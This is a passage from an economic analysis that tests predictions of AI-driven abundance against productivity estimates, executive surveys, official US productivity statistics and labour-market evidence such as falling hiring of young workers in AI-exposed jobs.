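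The calculation for 2% growth also assumes that people keep working once they receive the cheques. Growth that slow would probably mean that machines had not replaced most workers, so if millions of people quit, there would be less output to pay for the cheques. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped. One heir can stop working with little effect on total output, but everyone can have that choice only if machines can do the work.

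Musk's prediction extends beyond Americans. Paying $40,000 to each of eight billion people would cost $320 trillion a year, nearly three times what the world now produces. The payments would still take roughly all of the world's output after ten years of 10% growth, and nearly half after ten years of 20% growth. A smaller sum would meet the accepted standard in poorer countries, but money would still have to cross borders on a scale that no government has attempted.

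### Taxes, ownership and politics

Governments now collect much of their revenue from wages, which would shrink as a share of income in Restrepo's economy, so they would have to tax the owners of capital more to fund the cheques. If the cheques cost 34% of GDP and capital received half of all income, funding them from capital alone would take 68% of capital income, before any spending on schools or defence. If the cheques cost 7% of GDP and capital received 90% of income, the tax would take less than 8%. A modest tax would therefore be enough only if growth were extraordinary.

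People could also receive income as owners. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. A public fund could do this by holding shares in AI companies and data centres and paying everyone a dividend. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, a dividend of $40,000 would require $1 million of assets per resident, or $340 trillion in total, about ten times current GDP. No government could buy that much at market prices. A government could start with a small fund and let it grow, or require companies to hand over shares, which would amount to a tax. The advantage of a fund is that its shares would be harder to take away than a payment that legislators vote on every year.

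People can also buy shares, which makes Musk's advice against saving for retirement look risky. In Restrepo's model, wages level off and nearly all further growth in income goes to the owners of compute. Someone who sells their shares because they expect abundance gives up their claim to that growth and has to rely on government cheques. The advice makes sense only for someone confident that the cheques will be generous and arrive on time.

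Taxes and a fund would both need political support, which could become harder to win as machines take over more work. Thompson and colleagues warn that wealth could give the shareholders of AI companies enough power to decide how income is shared, just when workers needed transfers to live on. Workers today can stop production by striking. In the economy Restrepo models, a strike would cost the owners very little, so workers would have to rely on their votes. Workers would therefore probably find it easier to win a share of the income from AI while employers still needed them.

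Some people would want to keep working even with a secure income. Keynes thought most people would need a little work to be content. Thompson and colleagues add that as people's basic needs are met, they may look for jobs that let them create and learn, and that full automation could take those jobs away. For these people, work would be optional only if jobs they wanted still existed. Restrepo thinks some of those jobs would remain, particularly in hospitality, live performance and entertainment, although he does not expect their pay to rise.

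## How much productivity growth do current estimates credit to AI?

Generous cheques for everyone would be cheap only if AI raised output far above its present trend. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on productivity start from the tasks that make up jobs. They ask which tasks AI can help with, how much it saves on each, and how much of the economy those tasks account for.

### Adding up savings task by task

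Economists combine the answers with a rule called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

A technology can greatly improve one task and barely raise GDP if that task is a small part of the economy. Suppose processing invoices costs firms 5% of GDP and new software cuts that cost by a fifth. The people and equipment no longer needed can then produce something else, so output rises by about 1%. If invoices had cost only 0.1% of GDP, the same software would have raised output by about 0.02%.

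Acemoglu's low estimate, which he released in 2024, is this calculation with four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists. He put the tasks that AI could affect at 20% of GDP and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. He put the saving in labour costs on those tasks at 27%. Labour makes up only 53.5% of what the tasks cost, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. The gain is then:

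4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Spread over ten years, that is 0.07 percentage points a year. By the end of the decade it would be worth about $220 billion a year in a $33 trillion economy, or $640 per US resident. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, because better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more equipment, so the estimate is larger when quoted as a gain in GDP.

Acemoglu meant 0.66% as an upper limit, according to the abstract on The Living Library. He thought the true figure might be lower because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while much of the remaining work depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

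His estimate is now old. The 27% saving is an average from two experiments in 2022 and 2023, according to *AI Economics* (2026). In one, professional writers with an AI chatbot finished about 40% faster, and in the other, call-centre workers with an AI tool resolved 14% more issues per hour. People have since moved from asking chatbots questions to giving AI longer jobs. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports that its customers' sessions increasingly consist of long-running tasks that the AI works through by itself.

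The evidence on savings has changed less than the evidence on use. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found in August 2026 that 56.1% of businesses in its data paid for AI. But its economist, Ara Kharazian, said in the Fortune article *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) that, apart from coding agents, AI companies have not yet built a product that meaningfully raises the productivity of most white-collar workers. So 4.6% of tasks now looks low as a ten-year forecast of AI use, but it is less clear that 27% was too low an estimate of savings for the typical office job.

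### Anthropic's estimate and why it fell

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* applied the same method to the company's own users in November 2025. Researchers sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without help and how long the user took with Claude. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes unaided and that its help saved about 80% of the time.

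The researchers then matched the tasks to a US government catalogue of occupations, weighted each one by its share of the national wage bill, and assumed no gain on tasks missing from the sample. They estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, roughly doubling its rate since 2019, or about 1.1 points a year to TFP growth. The estimate assumes that AI stops improving and that the whole US economy adopts it within a decade, so Anthropic called it an exercise and not a prediction.

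Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years is about 16 times Acemoglu's. Acemoglu assumed that firms would use AI for under a quarter of the work it can help with, while Anthropic assumed they would use it for all of that work, which accounts for a factor of about four. Anthropic's larger savings on each task account for most of the rest. The range of tasks that AI can help with explains almost none of the gap, since *AI Economics* puts those tasks at 18 to 20% of wages in both studies.

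Those time savings are the weak point of the estimate. To check how well Claude judges the length of tasks, the researchers gave it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude did nearly as well as the developers, with a correlation of 0.44 between its estimates and the real times, against 0.50 for theirs. But the test covered only software, and only the time a job takes without AI. Claude also cannot see what happens after a conversation ends, when the user may spend more time checking and rewriting the answer. Randomised trials, which measure the whole job, have mostly found smaller savings, of between 14% and 56%, and some have found that AI slowed people down.

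Anthropic revised the estimate two months later because the first calculation had treated every answer as a success. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude judge whether each task had succeeded and multiplied the time saved by the success rate. On the Claude website, about 66% of tasks requiring a college education succeeded. The adjustment cut the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for conversations on the website, and to 1.0 for companies whose own software sends requests to Claude. The figures drop to between 0.6 and 0.8 if gains in some tasks also cannot make up for slow progress in others, a problem that economists call weak links.

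The revision did not reflect new findings about the economy, and the size of the discount will change. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful answers, and Appel and colleagues collected their data before Anthropic released its next major model.

The January report used a million conversations instead of 100,000, so many rare tasks appeared in the data, and Appel and colleagues had to decide how often a task must occur to be counted. They explain in a footnote that they set the minimum at 200 conversations because that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. A minimum of 15 would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. They call this increase mechanical, and 15 conversations in a million are weak evidence that a whole occupation will use AI for a task. Still, the choice of which tasks to include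 changed the result by more than 3 points, while the report's revision to allow for failures changed it by less than 1.

### What executives report

Surveys avoid most of these assumptions by asking firms directly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 748 US financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. About 59% of their firms had invested in AI in 2025.

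The researchers measured productivity in two ways. They asked each executive how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives the implied gain in revenue per worker.

| Average gain from AI | What executives perceived | What their revenue and job figures imply |
|---|---|---|
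| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, since a firm may work faster before it sells more. They point out that the gain executives perceived in 2025 is about the same as the gain their revenue forecasts imply for 2026. A delay would also fit research by Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto. She found that US manufacturers making heavy use of AI became about 1.3% less productive at first, as they reorganised, and that those that got through the transition later did better (권, 2026, *AI로 향후 10년간 노동생산성 연 1.8%P 상승"…화이트칼라 타격*, reporting from the American Economic Association's annual meeting).

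But the 2026 figure is a forecast. Executives who overrate what AI did for them last year may also overrate what it will do for their sales next year, in which case the numbers would match even though both were too high. The median executive expected AI to raise output per worker by 3% in 2026, but the median gain implied by the revenue and job figures was zero in both years.

Revenue per worker is also an imperfect guide to national productivity. In the survey, the gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to develop products or reach customers. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, its revenue per worker rises while the rival's falls, and the country is no richer. But if AI lowers costs across an industry and competition forces prices down, the gain will not show up in revenue.

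A larger survey, which Bloom presented at the San Francisco Federal Reserve in March 2026, also found small gains so far and hopes for larger ones. For *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 chief executives and finance chiefs in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They drew firms at random from those with at least ten employees and recruited the executives by phone to avoid having junior employees answer for the company.

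Klement reports in *High hopes* that 69% of the firms used AI. The executives thought it had raised sales per employee by a total of 0.3% over the previous three years and expected 1.4% over the next three. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that economists at the Federal Reserve Board also judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far.

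Bloom concluded in a presentation that firms expect AI to roughly double US productivity growth, and he wrote that the results had made him significantly more optimistic. The four-country average alone is too low to support that conclusion. It is a gain of 1.4% over three years, or just under half a point a year, and doubling the US rate would take nearly two points a year. American executives expected more than the average, but US employees asked the same question expected only 0.9% over three years.

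Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to lower US employment by about 0.4% in 2026, or 502,000 workers, with a margin of error from 78,000 to 925,000. Large firms planned cuts, while small ones expected to hire a little, and half of all firms said AI would replace none of their roles. Executives also expected the share of their workforce doing routine clerical work to fall by about 2 percentage points by 2028.

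In the four-country survey, American executives expected to lose 1.2% of jobs over three years, which is the same yearly rate of 0.4%. At that rate, about 4% of jobs would disappear in a decade. US employees expected AI to create jobs. Neither group predicted that work would become optional, though the executives' forecasts cover only existing firms, not companies that have yet to be founded.

### Why the estimates differ

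Two further studies follow Acemoglu's method. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula with more generous inputs and got 6.8% productivity growth over ten years. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. It gives three scenarios for the years to 2030 but doesn't assign them probabilities.

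| Estimate | Date | Method | AI assumed | Effect, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Task formula | AI doing 4.6% of tasks, with savings from 2022–23 experiments | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Task formula | AI doing 30% of tasks | 0.68 (TFP) |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Task formula, with Claude's estimates of time saved | Models of 2025, in use everywhere within ten years | 1.8 (labour productivity) |
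| Appel and colleagues | January 2026 | The same, less failed tasks | Models of November 2025, in use everywhere within ten years | 1.0–1.2 (labour productivity) |
| Baslandze and colleagues | March 2026 | Survey of 748 US executives | Whatever firms expect to use in 2026 | 1.8 (revenue per worker, 2026 only) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | March 2026 | Survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries | Whatever firms expect to use over three years | About 0.5 (sales per employee) |
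| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | Task model with three scenarios to 2030 | AI doing 4%, 12% or 30% of tasks | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 (TFP) |

In the task formula, TFP growth equals labour productivity growth multiplied by the labour share, which allows the rows to be compared. With a labour share of 60%, the revised Anthropic figure converts to 0.6 to 0.7 points of TFP growth, almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel found using a different method. Matthias Schief, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gave a range of 0.3 to 0.9 points for the United States at the meeting where McElheran spoke.

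Most of the remaining spread comes from how much work each economist expects AI to do. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by a factor of ten but use the same formula, so swapping their inputs shows which ones matter. Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI could affect 60% of the economy's tasks and that half of those would be profitable to automate, or 30% in all. Replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks with that 30%, while keeping his savings, raises his result from 0.66% to 4.3%. Using their savings with his 4.6% raises it only to 1.05%.

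Korinek and colleagues' scenarios follow the same pattern. The share of tasks that AI performs is 7.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while the gain on each task is 2.7 times as large. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more machines.

Savings per task still matter, as the comparison between Acemoglu and Anthropic showed. Trials can measure those savings, but not which tasks AI will be doing in 2036, because that depends on what future systems can do and how fast firms adopt them. The economists Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron blame the wide range of forecasts partly on models that focus too much on AI's current abilities, according to the summary of their paper in Brothers Judd Blog's *Subtracting Labor and Energy Costs…* (2026).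 Their own model, which accounts for AI's spread and its eventual reach within each job, predicts about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run, or about 6% of US GDP, and the loss of about 20 million American jobs.

### What these methods cannot tell us about full automation

The highest estimate in the table based on present systems is Anthropic's original 1.8 percentage points a year. If that came on top of growth of 1.8% a year, output per hour after ten years would be about 1.4 times today's level, compared with 1.2 times without AI. That would be excellent growth by recent standards, but far from abundance, and people would still use money.

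This is not evidence that Musk's scenario is impossible, though. Anthropic's researchers assumed zero gain for every task outside their sample, so restaurants, construction, retail and most hands-on health care contribute very little to the estimate, whatever robots may be able to do by 2036. They also left out any effect of AI on the pace of invention.

The formula also becomes unreliable for large savings, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Acemoglu multiplies by the percentage saved, whereas Anthropic uses the logarithm of how many times faster the work goes. The two methods give nearly the same result for a 10% saving (0.10 and 0.11), but they give 0.80 and 1.61 for an 80% saving, and 0.99 and 4.6 for a 99% saving.

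If machines did every task that people do, at no cost, neither method would give a result that applies to a real economy. With a labour share of 60%, the percentage method would put the total gain in TFP at 60%, which is less than 5% a year over a decade, and the logarithmic method would put it at infinity.

The surveys have a similar limit. Yotzov and colleagues let executives choose between small and large effects and counted every large gain as 7.5%, so a firm that expected AI to double its sales per employee would have counted the same as one that expected a 10% gain. Few executives probably expect a doubling, but the average could not have reflected it if they did.

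Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario comes closest to Musk's prediction. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15% a year, in the middle of the range that Amodei projects, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives total unemployment as nearly 12%. The model assumes that AI does this much work and cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

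The economist Ben Moll suspects that people in the AI industry predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy, Fortune reports. Anthropic's own November 2025 estimate gives him some support, since software developers account for 19% of its productivity gain, although all computing and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of US employment. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether other work will follow software. Korinek and colleagues do not try to settle this for physical work. They leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

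## What do official productivity figures show so far?

Official statistics measure changes in output per hour, whatever the cause. In the United States, output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and excludes government, non-profit organisations and households.

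Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish report on the same release, says output rose by 2.3% and hours by only 0.2%. The productivity figure will probably be revised up a little, because three weeks after the release another agency raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, mostly due to new data on software prices (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses, their productivity grew by about 2.4% over the year.

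The table compares the latest figure with those for earlier periods. The long-run average comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the averages for 2007–2019 and since 2019 from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and the revised figures for 2024 and 2025 from Parkiet. The figure for the internet boom is approximate.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
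|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1% |
| 1995–2004, the internet boom | about 3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at its average rate since 1947 and more slowly than in either of the previous two years.

Canada did worse than the United States in the second and third quarters of 2025. Global News' *Productivity and hourly wages see small bump amid economic worries* (2025) reports that Canadian businesses' output per hour fell by 1% in the second quarter and rose by 0.9% in the third, which left it almost where it had been at the start of the year. American output per hour rose by 2.3% over the same two quarters. Canadian firms can buy the same AI models, but they were also dealing with a trade war and wildfires, so we can learn little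 about AI from the gap. Canada's 0.9% rise would be 3.6% at an annual rate, the same as the American figure for the third quarter of 2026, but it followed a fall, so a single good quarter is weak evidence.

### Brynjolfsson's case that the take-off has begun

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. He pointed out that the government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. Because output had grown with barely more workers, he estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% that year, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He said several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a new trend.

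Part of the jump comes from the revision, which removed 403,000 jobs from the estimate, about a quarter of 1% of all US jobs. Dividing the same output by that much less work adds about a quarter of a point to productivity growth. The gain is real if the new job count is right, but it doesn't show why employers needed fewer people.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), published the same month, estimated growth of only 1.9% in 2025. The Bureau's current figure of 2.3% is halfway between the two estimates. Brynjolfsson's baseline also makes the jump look larger than it was. His 1.4% is the average for the 2010s, but output per hour grew by 2.1% a year between 2017 and 2025, according to the Bureau's index. Growth was higher in 2024 than in 2025, which weakens the case that 2025 was the turning point.

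### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson's argument also rests on a theory about timing that he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A technology that many industries can use, such as electricity or computing, brings benefits only after firms reorganise around it. Measured productivity falls or stagnates while they do so, then rises steeply, forming a J-shaped curve.

The dip comes partly from accounting. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) gives the example of a company that spends $100 million on a factory. Statisticians count that spending as investment and therefore as part of national output. If the company instead spends the money on developing its own AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff, they treat much of it as an ordinary running cost.

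Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce $100 of output an hour. The firm moves 100 of those hours to redesigning its work around AI. Weekly output for customers falls from $100,000 to $90,000, so measured output per hour falls to $90, although the staff are as capable as before. A year later the redesign is finished, everyone serves customers again, and the new methods raise output by a fifth, to $120 an hour. Measured productivity has risen by a third since the dip, but the methods improved by only a fifth. Some of the growth in what Brynjolfsson calls the "harvest phase" is therefore a one-time rebound.

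The theory has some historical support. Sytsma writes that American factories had electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after factories had changed their layouts to suit the new motors. Similarly, heavy spending on computers in the 1970s and 1980s preceded a surge in productivity in the late 1990s.

The theory is hard to test while the change is under way, because it does not specify how long the dip lasts. Slow growth can fit the theory if firms are still investing, and fast growth can fit if those investments have begun to raise output. Ma reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that a J-curve might or might not explain this.

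Evidence from inside firms suggests that any broad productivity gains from AI had not begun by 2025. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by The Economist, nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that some firms are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. He said most have not yet applied it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% are already getting large gains. He finds this encouraging, since firms in the first two groups can still catch up. But if so few firms are getting large gains, something other than AI probably explains most of the productivity growth in 2025.

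### What else raises output per hour

Economists divide growth in output per hour into three parts: more capital for each hour worked, a more skilled or experienced workforce, and the remainder, called total factor productivity (TFP). The San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also removes from TFP the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. If staff work harder through each hour, or a factory runs an extra shift, output rises because the firm is putting more in. According to the economics newsletter The Overshoot, that can be good for growth without making anyone more efficient.

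The table averages the quarterly rates in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) for the year to the second quarter of 2026.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| More intensive use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Remainder (adjusted TFP) | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

On these figures, better technology and organisation contributed nothing to the year's growth. Technology presumably did not get worse, so the negative number should not be taken literally. Nobody observes effort directly, and if firms are spending many hours on reorganising, the J-curve would also lower the remainder. The Bank made this estimate in August, before the Bureau raised its productivity figures for 2025 and for the second quarter of 2026.

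#### Data centres

One way spending on data centres can raise output per hour is through demand: construction firms and their suppliers receive more orders, and some fill them without hiring in proportion. The Economist cites an estimate by Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure compares the growth in this spending with the growth in GDP. It does not subtract imported equipment or account for what would have happened without the boom.

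Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the boom has raised American output. Building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes on imports, which do not add to American output. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total to 0.6%, since people spend more when their shares are worth more. Together, the two also cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, so roughly half of the extra output came from extra workers. Output per hour therefore rose by perhaps 0.3% in total, spread over several years. The simulation does not include any gain from using the data centres.

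The other effect works through capital. Having more servers per worker raises output per worker, even if the economy uses each server no better than before. FRED Blog (2026) points out that data centres could therefore raise labour productivity while their effect on TFP stays uncertain. In Sytsma's breakdown, capital per hour added about 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the 2010s and 0.9 points from 2023. This contribution lasts only as long as firms keep adding capital faster than hours.

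#### Pandemic staffing

Capital per hour may have risen partly because hours worked grew slowly. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributes the recent productivity pickup to employers who kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic for fear of being unable to rehire. As demand grew, those employers could produce more without hiring, so output per hour rose with no new technology. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) reports his finding that, across industries, the amount of pandemic overstaffing predicted productivity gains, while none of six measures of exposure to AI did so to a statistically significant degree.

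Luck also finds that capital grew more slowly in this period than before. This may be consistent with Sytsma's finding, because capital per hour can still rise if growth in hours slowed even more. The hoarding explanation implies that the gains will end once employers have used up their spare staff. Carollo and colleagues likewise think that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

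#### Immigration and temporary work

Average productivity can also rise because less productive workers leave. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and 10 produce $40, for an average of $94. If two of the ten leave the country, the average rises to about $95.10, an increase of 1.2%, although total output has fallen and none of the remaining workers produces more.

The Economist argues that tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction, and a sharp fall in temporary employment have both had this effect. The Bureau's headline figure excludes farms, so only the loss of construction workers and temporary staff could have affected it. The effect was probably modest. In Sytsma's breakdown, changes in the quality of the workforce, including changes in who is working, added 0.4 points a year from 2023, compared with 0.2 in the 2010s.

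### How much is left for AI

The Economist also directly estimates that AI raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over a year. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and workplace studies found that AI raised productivity by 15 to 30%. Multiplying the extra 1.6% of hours by those gains gives 0.24 to 0.48%. The Economist considers its estimate too generous because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively. AI use has grown since mid-2025, so the same calculation might give a higher figure today.

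Furman told 冯 that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, a period in which output per hour rose by about 15%. He expects growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

### How far this is from what 2036 requires

At the current growth rate, output per hour will rise by less than a quarter by 2036. If hours stay the same, Musk's claim about humanoid robots requires output per hour to at least triple, or grow by about 12% a year, more than five times the current rate. If people worked half as many hours because work had become optional, output per hour would have to rise sixfold to triple output per person, which means growth of nearly 20% a year.

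Growth on that scale has not begun. GDP misses some of AI's benefits because it largely leaves out free services such as chatbots. But if true growth were 10% rather than the reported 2.1%, statisticians would have missed about $2 trillion of American business output in a single year, or almost $6,000 per resident.

The figures are much less informative about whether a break is coming. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares the present with the mid-1990s. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP around mid-1996, as it has recently, and few people recognised the boom until it was well under way. The Bank's economists call this a reason for cautious optimism. But that boom brought growth of about 3% a year, so a repeat would fall far short of tripling output by 2036.

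The later a break comes, the faster output per hour would have to grow afterwards to triple by 2036. In the table, output per hour keeps growing by 2.1% a year until the break.

| Break begins | Growth needed each year from then until 2036 |
|---|---|
| Now | 12% |
| 2028 | 14% |
| 2031 | 22% |
| 2034 | 59% |

From 2031 the required rate would be above the top of the range that Amodei projects.

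## What do jobs, wages and the labour share show so far?

AI could affect jobs even while productivity grows slowly, since firms may already be hiring fewer people for work that AI can do. The headline US figures show little sign of this. In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0%, labour force participation was 61.8% and the average private-sector working week was 34.4 hours, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*.

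The low unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* reports 6.9 million unemployed people, down from 7.8 million a year earlier. But the labour force shrank by about a million over that year, so the number of people with jobs barely changed. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) attributes the smaller workforce to retiring baby boomers and the government's immigration crackdown. Some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. AI's effect is therefore hard to see in national totals, so researchers compare groups of workers instead.

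### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks how the mix of occupations has changed since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. They found a broadly stable labour market over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

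A dissimilarity index measures how much the mix of occupations has changed, as the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. Suppose 50 of 100 workers are clerks, 30 are carers and 20 are drivers, and a few years later the numbers are 45, 34 and 21. Five workers would have to switch to restore the old mix, so the index is 5%.

The mix of US jobs was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI spread through workplaces, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). In June 2026 the Yale Budget Lab still found no major unemployment from AI and compared AI's effect to that of the early internet, according to Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026).

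The timing is good evidence that AI did not cause all of the change. But the index does not separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, earlier over-hiring or immigration, any of which can change the mix of occupations. It would also stay at zero if every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, and it would hardly move if firms stopped hiring 23-year-old programmers but kept their older ones.

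### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for that kind of change in records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

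The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The declines are largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between them to test alternative explanations.

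| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Higher interest rates can slow hiring, and US rates began rising in March 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for rates changes the results very little, but the adjustment uses pre-2020 data that mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. Better evidence against this explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

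Over-hiring is a more serious rival explanation. During the pandemic, employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022, relative employment in the exposed jobs was back at its 2018–19 level. A simple correction should have ended there, but it fell another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference.

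Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The adjustment is useful because young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

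The main tests do not account for immigration. If the immigration crackdown mostly removed workers from construction and similar jobs, which have low exposure to AI, it would have narrowed the gap. If fewer foreign graduates entered office jobs, that would have widened it.

Critics have questioned the cause and size of the gap. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and weak hiring of young people, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and disagree most about education,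 health care and public administration.

Young people's prospects in white-collar industries have probably worsened, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new college graduates in the fields most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

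### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if white-collar employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

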